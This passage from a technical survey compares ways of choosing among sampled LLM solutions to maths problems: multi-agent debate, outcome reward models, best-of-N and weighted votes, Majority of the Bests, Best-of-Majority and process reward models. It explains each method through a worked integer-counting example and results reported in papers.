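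Choi and colleagues also checked the theory by plotting the agents' average accuracy from round one to round five, and found nearly flat lines on most benchmarks. But for Qwen on GSM8K, the line starts at 77.4%, while single agents scored 87.1%. On arithmetic, it starts at 54.0%, while single agents scored 81.4%. It seems that most of the loss came in the first exchange and that the theory fits only the later rounds.

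Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that debate can beat the initial vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set out the assumptions of both theories side by side. In the theory of Hu and colleagues, each response depends on a hidden concept, roughly a way of understanding the problem. Given that concept, the response does not depend on the question or the earlier discussion. An agent infers the concept from the responses it reads, weighting each possible concept by the probability that it would have produced all of them. The theory also assumes that at least one of the first responses fits the true concept better than any false one.

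This lets the content of a solution matter. Suppose a solution that omits the zeros is three times as likely under the mistaken understanding of the counting problem as under the correct one, and a solution that includes (0, 5) is 1,000 times as likely under the correct one. Four solutions that omit the zeros favor the mistaken understanding by 3⁴, or 81 to 1. Adding one solution that includes (0, 5) changes the odds to about 12 to 1 for the correct understanding. The tally model would count that solution as one vote for the answer 12, the same as a solution with no argument.

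However, one good solution is not always enough. If naming the pair were only 20 times as likely under the correct understanding, the four omissions would still outweigh it. The theorem that debate beats the vote needs further conditions, which Yoa and colleagues describe as mild. These must exclude cases like this one. Both theorems can hold. The practical question is whether language models respond to the arguments they read or mainly to how many agents gave each answer.

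Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze any agent that reached the right answer, so that debate could only correct errors. After five rounds on formal logic, this raised accuracy from 50.0% to 68.3%. They write that this version always beats voting by a large margin, but on arithmetic it reached 94.0%, against 99.0% for the plain vote. Without the answer key, they tried either freezing agents that agreed with the majority or having each agent adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both rules raised Qwen's average after two rounds to about 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from a vote with no debate.

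### Attempts to make debate worth its cost

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge conflicting solutions. The model first writes eight solutions to each training problem. In the better of two variants, the system picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, puts them in random order, and has the model write new solutions after reading both. Training rewards correct final answers in both the original and the new solutions.

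Their theory adds a term for the agent's own critique to the tally model. Suppose an agent on the counting problem counts the eight answers it reads, then adds two units to the tally for 12 because it has checked the pair (0, 5). The expected tally for 12 is then 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 out of 18, so the probability of 12 rises from 0.375 to 0.444, equal to that of the answer 8. As the tallies grow, the same critique has less effect in each later round. The agents' answers also become more alike as they read the same text, so the final vote has fewer effectively independent voters. This would explain why debate often improves for a round or two and then gets worse.

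With five copies of the trained Qwen3-8B-Base, one round of debate raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 61.6%. With the same base model after ordinary training, debate lowered it from 54.2% to 53.6%. Training made debate more useful, but the debate used ten calls and the vote used five, and Liu and colleagues don't report a vote over ten samples. Their votes over 32 samples from the trained model beat the debate on the three competition sets. On AIME 2024, for instance, the vote scored 43.4% and the debate 37.9%. These votes used more than three times as many calls as the debate, but without its long prompts, so either method might score higher if both used the same amount of compute.

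Nguyen and colleagues change what the agents read by having a separate language model select the solutions that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The agents receive these solutions unaltered, along with the majority answer and a measure of each solution's uncertainty. With four agents on GSM8K, the method beat the vote by 12.1 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.7 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.6 for Falcon3-7B, but scored 0.2 points below the vote for Llama3.1-8B.

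The largest of these gains is doubtful. The paper gives separate voting baselines for debates in which agents read all their peers' responses and debates in which they read only some. Agents don't read each other's responses when voting, so the two baselines should be about equal, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K they are 49.4% and 60.4%. Against the second baseline, the method's gain is 3.6 points. The paper also reports the better of two debate rounds, which favors debate, and compares 12 agent calls plus the filtering with a vote over four answers. It doesn't test a vote that uses as much compute as the debate.

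Yoa and colleagues' system starts with a single agent and estimates its confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its final answer. If confidence is high enough, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the solution and the first agent revises it. Further agents can help if confidence is still too low.

With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, this method scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote over seven samples scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and standard debate among three agents scored 74.8% with 11,800. A vote over five runs of the method scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, 1.6 points (eight problems) above the seven-sample vote. This is the closest these papers come to comparing methods at similar token use.

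Standard debate did beat voting in one of their mathematics tests. On 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% with debate and 84.7% with voting, but debate used about two and a half times as many tokens. These scores are odd because a single GPT-4.1-mini agent got 79.8% on those problems and only 73.0% on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard ones. A difference in how the software read or graded the answers might explain this.

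The savings depend on how well confidence predicts correctness. Among 2,000 MATH-500 responses from the two models, 85.5% of answers in the highest confidence group were right, compared with 50.9% in the lowest. About one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and the system would return most of these without consulting another agent. This could easily happen with the counting problem. Once the model has written an incomplete list of eight pairs and stated that it is complete, it will give the token 8 a probability close to 1, because the omission happened earlier in the text.

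## Outcome reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives each candidate solution a score q between 0 and 1, meant to estimate the probability that its final answer is correct. These scores can serve as weights in a weighted vote. Training an ORM requires problems with known answers, but nobody has to read the solutions.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) described the method and introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a generator, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, on about 7,500 GSM8K problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labeled each solution 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 if it didn't. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. If the counting problem were in the training set, the three candidates ending in 12 would be labeled 1 and the other five 0.

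The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For a solution with label y and score q, it is

L = −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q),

and training reduces its average over all the solutions. A correct solution with a score of 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. If 30% of the solutions that look alike to the model are correct, their average loss is lowest at q = 0.3, so the score can be read as a probability. Cobbe and colleagues in fact used the squared error (y − q)², which is lowest at the same point, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

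The verifier in "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" predicted after every token of a solution whether the final answer would be correct. It learned more slowly than a verifier that made a single prediction at the end, but it was less prone to overfitting and ended up more accurate. It is still an outcome model because the individual steps have no labels of their own.

With 100 candidates per problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution. The verifier gave no benefit when the training set was small. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then declined.

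### Turning scores into one answer

Suppose an ORM scores the eight candidates for the counting problem as follows.

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Sum | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.30, 0.45 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.60 | 3 | 1.85 | 0.617 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.90 |

Best-of-N returns 16, because the candidate that counts 0 and −0 separately has the highest ORM score. Majority vote returns 8, the most common answer. The weighted vote adds the scores for each answer and returns 12, which is the correct answer. The candidates ending in 12 have a higher total score than either the single candidate ending in 16 or the larger group of low-scoring candidates ending in 8.

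Cobbe and colleagues tried a compromise in which only the highest-scoring candidates vote. In this example, the top four are the 16 and the three 12s, so 12 wins. They found that the best number of voters was three to five for 100 candidates and about 30 for 3,200.

A weighted vote can also give the scores more or less influence. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, rescale each score and raise it to a power α, tuned on separate problems. In the example, without the rescaling, α = 0 gives a plain vote and returns 8, α = 1 returns 12, and α = 3 returns 16, by 0.729 to 0.725. A very large α always gives the same answer as best-of-N.

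The weighted vote therefore depends on the scale of the scores, even if their order is right. Suppose another ORM halves the distance between each score and 1, so that 0.70 becomes 0.85 and 0.30 becomes 0.65. The sums are then 2.75 for the answer 8, 2.43 for 12 and 0.95 for 16, so the weighted vote returns 8. Best-of-N still returns 16 because the ranking hasn't changed.

### Misleading labels and unfamiliar candidates

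A final-answer label marks a solution as good if its answer is correct, even if the reasoning is faulty. Suppose a candidate for the counting problem lists the eight pairs made from 3 and 4, then adds four "for the four quadrants" and answers 12. Its label is 1 because 12 is correct. The same method also gives 12 for x² + y² = 13, which has eight integer solutions, and an ORM that has learned to reward the method would give that wrong answer a high score.

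Such labels should be more common on hard problems, where a checker's maximum precision is lower. Suppose every sound solution reaches the right answer, and so do 2% of the unsound ones. If 60% of all solutions have the right answer, about 1% of those are unsound, but if only 4% have the right answer, about half of those are unsound. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts checked accepted solutions and found more false positives among those for problems that had needed more attempts.

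Yue and Qu's study of geometry problems suggests that solutions with correct answers may often have unsound reasoning. For each of 195 problems, they took a high-scoring solution with the correct numerical answer and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without giving it the answer, to check whether the given facts supported the reasoning. It classified 12 solutions as supported, 181 as refuted and two as uncertain. By contrast, Brown and colleagues had judged the reasoning sound in most GSM8K solutions with correct answers. GPT-5.4 may have been too strict, since about 12% of its refutations concerned facts that the problem text left partly open. But human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts on correct-answer solutions and agreed with all of them.

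An ORM can also do worse on candidates unlike those it was trained on. Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results when they started the verifier from the generator instead of the original language model, perhaps because a verifier started this way already models the generator's writing. Yue and Qu pooled candidates from all problems and measured the chance that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one. It was about 0.90 on familiar kinds of problems and 0.82 on a harder set with candidates from a different generator. The problems and the generator both changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. Training the ORM to rank candidates within groups raised accuracy by 4.9 points on part of the harder set but lowered it by 9.2 points on an older set.

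### How more candidates can favor errors

Best-of-N can get worse as N grows, as it did with one of the two invented scorers and in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking, though it can happen without any intent to fool the scorer.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly

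μ + σ√(2 ln n).

The mean score matters most when n is small, but the spread matters more as n grows. Suppose the scores of correct candidates have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong candidates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. These scores could be log-odds, which rank candidates in the same order as probabilities. At n = 10, the approximate maxima are 4.1 for correct candidates and 3.7 for wrong ones. At n = 1,000, they are 5.7 and 6.1, so the model tends to select a wrong candidate.

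Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossover,

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. In this example n* is about 90. If the standard deviation of the wrong candidates' scores rises from 1.5 to 2, n* falls to about 3. The formula gives only a rough scale, because it ignores how many of the n candidates are correct, and the most accurate sample size may be somewhat different.

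Yano and colleagues used six general-purpose reward models to score the samples released by Brown and colleagues. Correct candidates had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had a wider spread, and this combination eventually makes accuracy decline as N grows. When correct candidates have the wider spread, accuracy approaches 1, but the failure rate under this model falls only roughly as a power of N, compared with exponentially for a perfect selector.

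They also propose a stopping rule that needs no answer key. After at least 32 candidates, the system fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct candidates. It stops if the other distribution is wider and the estimated n* is no larger than the number already drawn. With the reward model most prone to overoptimization, the rule improved accuracy and saved samples on the problem sets where best-of-N accuracy would have declined, but it did not improve accuracy on the others. The assumption could fail badly on a problem where the ORM prefers a common error, because the rule would treat the wrong candidates as correct.

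### Majority of the Bests

Best-of-N also depends on luck, because a single overrated candidate can decide the result. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) found that best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success on about 175 of 500 mathematics problems. On many of these problems, best-of-N returns the correct answer more often than any other answer, even though a single run often misses it.

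Running best-of-N many times and taking a vote would be expensive, so they reuse the candidates already drawn. The algorithm, published in November 2025, has four steps:

1. Draw m candidates at random from the pool of N, allowing repeats.
2. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat this many times, for instance 10,000.
4. Return the answer recorded most often.

There is also an exact formula, so the repetitions aren't strictly necessary. If no scores are tied, the candidate ranked i-th from the bottom wins a draw with probability (i/N)^m − ((i − 1)/N)^m. Majority of the Bests is therefore a weighted vote whose weights depend only on rank. For the counting problem, the shares of the draws that each answer wins are:

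| Size of draw (m) | Answer 8 | Answer 12 | Answer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.516 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.545 | 0.330 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.524 | 0.414 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.482 | 0.487 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.340 | 0.656 |

At m = 1 this is a majority vote, for m = 2 to 4 it returns 12, and from m = 5 it returns the same answer as best-of-N. Setting m equal to N would reduce the method to best-of-N, since the top candidate would appear in at least 63% of the draws and win each of them.

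Rakhsha and colleagues suggest setting m to the square root of N, rounded down, or choosing it with an adaptive rule. The rule tries sizes N, 0.75N, 0.75²N and so on, and finds where the shares change least between consecutive sizes. On the counting problem, the square root gives m = 2 and the smallest change is between 4 and 3, so either method returns 12. The more generous ORM described above would not change this answer, because it does not change the ranking.

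The method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of three small open generators, two general-purpose reward models and five benchmarks. On MATH-500 with 128 candidates, the adaptive version scored between 2.5 and 11.4 points higher than best-of-N. But best-of-N was a weak baseline there, doing worse than a plain majority vote in five of the six combinations. The adaptive version's gain over the weighted vote was between 0 and 2.5 points, averaging about 1.4.

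The weighted vote did much worse on one test of common-sense questions, scoring 54.9% compared with 76.2% for a plain vote and 77.4% for Majority of the Bests. One possible cause is that some reward models produce negative scores, so each additional candidate with a negative score lowers the total for its answer.

The method does worse than best-of-N on problems that the generator rarely solves but the reward model judges well. If only one of 128 candidates is correct, best-of-N can find it by scoring them all, but a sample of 11 will usually not include it.

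### Best-of-Majority

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, October 2025) uses vote counts to limit which answers the reward model can choose. The system groups candidates by answer, discards every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest mean score. On the counting problem, a threshold of 20% removes the answer 16, and 12 wins with a mean score of 0.617, against 0.375 for 8. A threshold of 10% would keep 16, which would win, and a threshold of 40% would leave only 8.

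The threshold exists because a reward model can be accurate on average and still be very wrong about rare answers. If its mean squared error over the generator's samples is ε², the squared error on an answer with probability π can be as high as ε²/π. With ε² = 0.01, the score of an answer that appears 25% of the time can be off by at most 0.2, but the score of one that appears 1% of the time can be off by 1, the full range of the score. A larger sample includes more of these rare answers, and best-of-N can select any of them.

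Di and colleagues prove that, with the right threshold, no selector has a better worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. In the proof, however, the threshold is three quarters of the generator's probability of giving the correct answer, which a real system doesn't know. They therefore tried several thresholds. These are the accuracies, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with a reward model trained on mathematics, using 500 samples per problem for MATH-500 and AIME 2024 and 2,000 for GSM8K:

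| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.4 | 36.7 | 82.7 |
| Highest mean score, no threshold | 83.6 | 53.3 | 83.6 |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 0.3% | 86.0 | 56.7 | 85.3 |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 1.5% | 87.4 | 50.0 | 86.2 |

Di and colleagues call the second row best-of-N, although it ranks answers by their mean score rather than by their best candidate's score. The thresholds are low despite the method's name. With 500 samples, 0.3% requires an answer to appear twice and 1.5% requires it to appear eight times. The higher threshold did better on MATH-500 and GSM8K but worse on AIME 2024, where correct answers are probably rarer. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there from 53.3% to 56.7% is one problem.

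### When to vote

Both remedies favor answers that several candidates share, which is a disadvantage when few candidates reach the correct answer. Yue and Qu measured this on 441 geometry problems, nearly all of which an existing symbolic solver had failed to solve. A model based on Qwen2.5-7B generated 16 candidates per problem, and an ORM of the same size, trained on 31,701 solutions with final-answer labels, scored the candidates. Yue and Qu then sorted the problems by how many of the 16 candidates were correct.

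| Correct candidates out of 16 | Best-of-16 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.76% | 4.87% |
| 2 | 26.59% | 13.53% |
| 3 or more | 67.66% | 75.63% |

When only one candidate was correct, the weighted vote did worse than a random choice, which would be right 6.25% of the time. For example, a single correct candidate with a score of 0.90 loses a weighted vote to three wrong ones that share an answer and score 0.35 each. Best-of-N avoids this problem but still usually fails, because some wrong candidate tends to score higher than the correct one. With three or more correct candidates, the weighted vote beat best-of-N by 7.97 points (95% interval 4.99 to 11.08), since one wrong candidate with too high a score could no longer decide the result.

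The comparison doesn't prove that the number of correct candidates causes the difference, because problems with more correct candidates are also easier. Yue and Qu partly addressed this with 75 problems that had one or two correct candidates in some sets of samples and three or more in others. The weighted vote was 24.7 points more accurate on the sets with three or more.

A system doesn't have the correct answer, so it can't count the correct candidates and choose a rule on that basis. In the running example, best-of-N would be the right rule for the same scores if the correct answer were 16. But the system can count how many candidates give each answer. If no answer appears more than twice, the correct one doesn't either, and these results favor best-of-N. If a few answers each appear several times, the weighted vote is safer, although it will miss a correct answer that appears only once.

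Over all 441 problems, the weighted vote scored 38.0%, best-of-16 scored 36.5% and a plain majority vote scored 33.6%, while coverage was 68.9%. These totals imply that roughly half the problems had three or more correct candidates and about a fifth had one or two. A system given the number of correct candidates for each problem, and always using the better of the weighted vote and best-of-16 for that number, would therefore reach only about 40%. Making the ORM's scores more accurate may improve results more. On an older set of 184 hard geometry problems, replacing the 7-billion-parameter ORM with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the weighted vote from 53.4% to 57.6%.

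## Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1 to estimate whether that step is correct. Suppose one candidate that answers 8 on the counting problem has three steps. The first computes 9 + 16 = 25, the second lists the eight pairs that use 3 and 4, and the third states that the list is complete. A PRM might score these steps 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, which places the error in the last one.

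In practice, a step is usually a paragraph, because most software splits solutions at blank lines. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that this produces uneven steps. Some solutions had many fragments too short to make a complete point, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. Before human experts marked the solutions, the team removed the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones between complete steps.

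After the first error, it becomes unclear what counts as a correct step. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows can be valid even though it starts from a wrong value. Zheng and colleagues therefore asked their experts to mark only the first error, and developers often train PRMs only on the steps up to that point.

### Where the step labels come from

PRM training usually minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as ORM training, but computes it at the end of every step, so each step needs a label. The labels can come from people, from continuing the solution many times from that step, or from another language model.

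Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people judge the steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. Researchers were still training on the resulting dataset, PRM800K, in 2026. Human marking is slow and expensive. For their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions being marked because no three of up to five annotators gave the same verdict.

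Math-Shepherd labels each step of a solution using only the problem's known final answer. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and the label depends on how many continuations reach that answer. Alibaba's Qwen team applied this method to about 500,000 problems, with eight continuations per step, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Their soft label was the share of the eight continuations that succeeded, and their hard label was 1 if any succeeded. At eight continuations per step, a problem with seven solutions of seven steps each needs 392 continuations.

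This procedure measures the chance of still reaching the right answer, not whether the step is correct. For example, the claim that the list of eight pairs is complete is false, but if a quarter of continuations add the missing pairs and reach the right answer, its soft label will be around 0.25. The hard label will be 1 if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, which has probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 0.90, so the hard label will usually mark the false claim as correct.

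On a difficult problem, a correct step can get a bad label. If only 5% of continuations from a correct first step reach the answer, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, which gives the step a hard label of 0. A stronger model would reach the answer from more of these correct steps, but also from more incorrect ones. Unsound methods that happen to reach the answer get good labels too, as they do in ORM training.

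*SCAN* (2025), a method for cleaning up such labels, aims to reduce both their noise and the computation needed to produce them. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2026), Han, Buntine and Shareghi reduce the computation by first checking the steps where the generator's uncertainty rises most. They label a step wrong only if continuations from it do worse than fresh attempts at the problem, which protects correct steps on hard problems from being mislabeled.

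However, Han and colleagues assume that every step is correct in a solution with the right final answer. The experts who marked ProcessBench found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of such solutions for GSM8K and 18.8% for MATH. The figures were 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, two sets of harder competition problems.

The remaining source of labels is a language model that reads a solution and judges each step. This avoids the continuations, but the judge's mistakes become training labels. Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on all three kinds of labels. They tested how well each PRM finds errors using ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions. For each solution, a model must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score on each of four problem sets is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and on those without them. They also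 tested best-of-8 selection on seven other benchmarks, using candidates written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
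| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions. Of these two, the judge's labels were better for finding errors. Human labels did best with the fewest samples, even though they covered only MATH problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data was far too lenient. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones.

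The team then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Better error detection did not lead to better selection. The four best-of-8 results differ by less than two points, and all are below the 66.2% that majority voting scored on the same candidates. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N is a biased test of a PRM because it gives the PRM credit for choosing a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. They also found that existing PRMs often give their lowest score to the final-answer step, which suggests these models have partly become outcome models. This is a good reason to test error detection separately. But for a user who wants only the number, best-of-N accuracy is the relevant measure, and by that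 measure these PRMs were not worth running.

### Turning step scores into one score

A system has to combine each candidate's step scores to compare whole candidates. Suppose a typical candidate for each of the three answers to the counting problem has three steps.

| Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.257 | 0.717 | 0.30 |
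| 12 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.612 | 0.850 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.95, 0.40, 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.350 | 0.757 | 0.92 |

Ranking the candidates by the minimum, product or mean of their step scores selects 12, but ranking them by the last step's score selects 16. The candidate that answers 16 goes wrong in its second step, which counts each pair containing a zero twice, but its third step correctly adds 8 and 8. The last step's score is suitable only if the PRM has learned to score the whole solution so far, not just the newest step.

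The other three rules have weaknesses too. The product penalizes length, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 scores 0.60, less than the 0.64 for one with two steps at 0.80. The mean can hide a fatal error, since nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still average 0.86. The minimum depends entirely on one score, which may be the one the PRM got wrong.

The choice often matters less than this example suggests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tried all four rules and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead overall. Like an ORM's score, the combined score can be used in best-of-N or to weight votes.

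### Step labels compared with outcome labels

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues made an early comparison of outcome labels and step labels on mathematical word problems. They found that outcome labels gave similar final-answer accuracy with less supervision, but that step labels were necessary for faithful reasoning, according to *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Lee and colleagues add that the accuracy finding concerned training the generator, not choosing among its finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues later found that PRMs did better on harder problems, which established step labels as the standard way to build a strong verifier for mathematics.

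Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison under more equal conditions, training an ORM and a PRM from the same base model. They also trained a version of each that writes out an analysis before its verdict. For mathematics, they used PRM800K's human labels and had each model choose among 16 candidate solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. The PRM did better than the ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had found. The smaller ORM, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than a majority vote.

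The advantage disappeared in models trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, health and physics. The ordinary ORM and PRM performed about equally. Of the four models, the outcome model that writes an analysis was the most accurate, and the process model that writes one was the least accurate.

This result doesn't show that step labels are useful only in mathematics, because people labeled the mathematical steps while a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labeled the rest. To test whether bad labels could explain the result, Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's labels and found that the ordinary PRM's accuracy was highly sensitive to this noise. An ORM avoids the problem because a program can check a final answer against the key.

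An ORM can still use the steps. When the researchers replaced the intermediate steps of some solutions with steps from other solutions but kept the endings the same, the ORMs became much less accurate.

### High scores for wrong steps

A wrong solution often contains many correct steps, so most step labels tend to be positive. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that 73.1% of steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. They argue that training on such data makes PRMs too likely to accept wrong steps. On PRMBench, another test of step-level judgment, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of correct steps and 69.3% of wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues developed that model with their own filtered labels, so PRM800K's imbalance can't fully explain its errors.

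Their remedy, called PRISM, trains on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same opening. If r⁺ is the score of the correct step and r⁻ the score of the wrong one, the loss is

−ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The loss is large when the wrong step scores higher than the correct one. On the counting problem, the correct step might be "now add the pairs with a zero" and the wrong one "the list is complete", both following the same eight pairs. PRM800K provided about 26,000 such pairs of steps. The team expanded these to about 220,000 by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, because they come too early. These later steps can be true, so the PRM may learn to penalize solutions that skip ahead as well as those that make mistakes.

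PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but it also cut the share of correct steps accepted from 95.4% to 87.3%. For a rough estimate of the effect on whole solutions, suppose each has ten steps, the checker accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, and its errors are independent across steps. The original PRM then accepts 62% of sound solutions and 45% of those with exactly one wrong step, while PRISM accepts 26% and 14%. If half the candidates are sound and the rest have one wrong step, the precision ceiling rises from 0.58 to 0.65, but the system needs more candidates because it rejects most of the sound ones.

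In selection tests on 100 MATH-500 problems, PRISM improved accuracy with both a Qwen and a Llama generator. The gains were larger with Llama, whose solutions are probably less like the PRM's training data. Agrawal and colleagues call these tests best-of-N, but they chose the answers by a weighted vote.

### Reasoning that corrects itself

Reasoning models often write long drafts in which they abandon an approach or go back to correct a mistake. A model solving the counting problem might write that the eight pairs are the only ones, then write "Wait, x can also be 0", add four more and answer 12. If the PRM correctly gives the false claim 0.30, the solution's minimum score can't be higher than 0.30, however good the correction is.

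Long solutions also give a PRM more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently, it will reject at least one step in 23% of correct five-step solutions and 79% of correct thirty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's error has a bound that does not depend on length.

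The measurements only partly support this. As solutions grew longer, both kinds of PRM became worse than the ORMs at judging whether the final answer was right. But across the 14 fields, the correlation between average length and improvement over majority vote was practically zero (−0.058) for the ordinary PRM and −0.608 for the PRM that writes an analysis.

Lee and colleagues also tested PRMs on what they call "aha" solutions, which contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. PRMs did particularly badly on these solutions, which make up 15.3% of ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues present the same 521 solutions as evidence of flawed reasoning behind right answers. Some may contain real corrections, while in others two errors may cancel or the method may be unsound, but neither paper separates these cases. Rejecting such a solution is a mistake if the user wants only the answer, but it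 can be right if the user wants a valid argument.

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven existing reward models, most of them PRMs, on long drafts. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, generated the candidates for problems from six sets of competition mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Candidates | Majority vote | Best existing reward model | Number of the seven above the vote | TrajSelector |
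|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 2 | 52.0 |
| 10 | 46.1 | 49.1 | 5 | 53.3 |
| 16 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 0 | 55.8 |
| 32 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 1 | 58.8 |

The result at ten candidates is the exception, but the vote scored unusually low there, slightly below a random choice. With 16 or 32 candidates, voting nearly always worked better than using these reward models.

TrajSelector is a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the generator's internal activations at the end of each step, rather than the text, and averages the step scores. It needs no step labels because every step inherits the label of the final answer. This rule can mislabel steps, so the scorer has a third "buffer" class for doubtful steps, in addition to right and wrong. The loss for a step in a solution with the right answer is −ln(p_right + p_buffer), so the scorer can put a bad step in the buffer class instead of having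 to rate it as right.

With 32 candidates, TrajSelector solved 137 of the 260 problems and majority vote solved 124. Yu and colleagues trained TrajSelector on Qwen3-8B's own solutions, an advantage the older models lacked, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from its design.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address corrections directly. They point out that PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so a PRM trained on it sees no labels for what follows. Their model predicts two probabilities for each step t. The break probability αₜ is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability βₜ is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If gₜ is the probability that no error remains after step t, then

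gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ, with g₀ = 1.

Suppose the self-correcting candidate has break probabilities of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.05 over its three steps, and repair probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.90. Then g is 0.95 after the first step, 0.285 after the false claim and 0.914 after the correction. The final value is the score for the whole candidate. If repair were impossible, the score would be 0.271.

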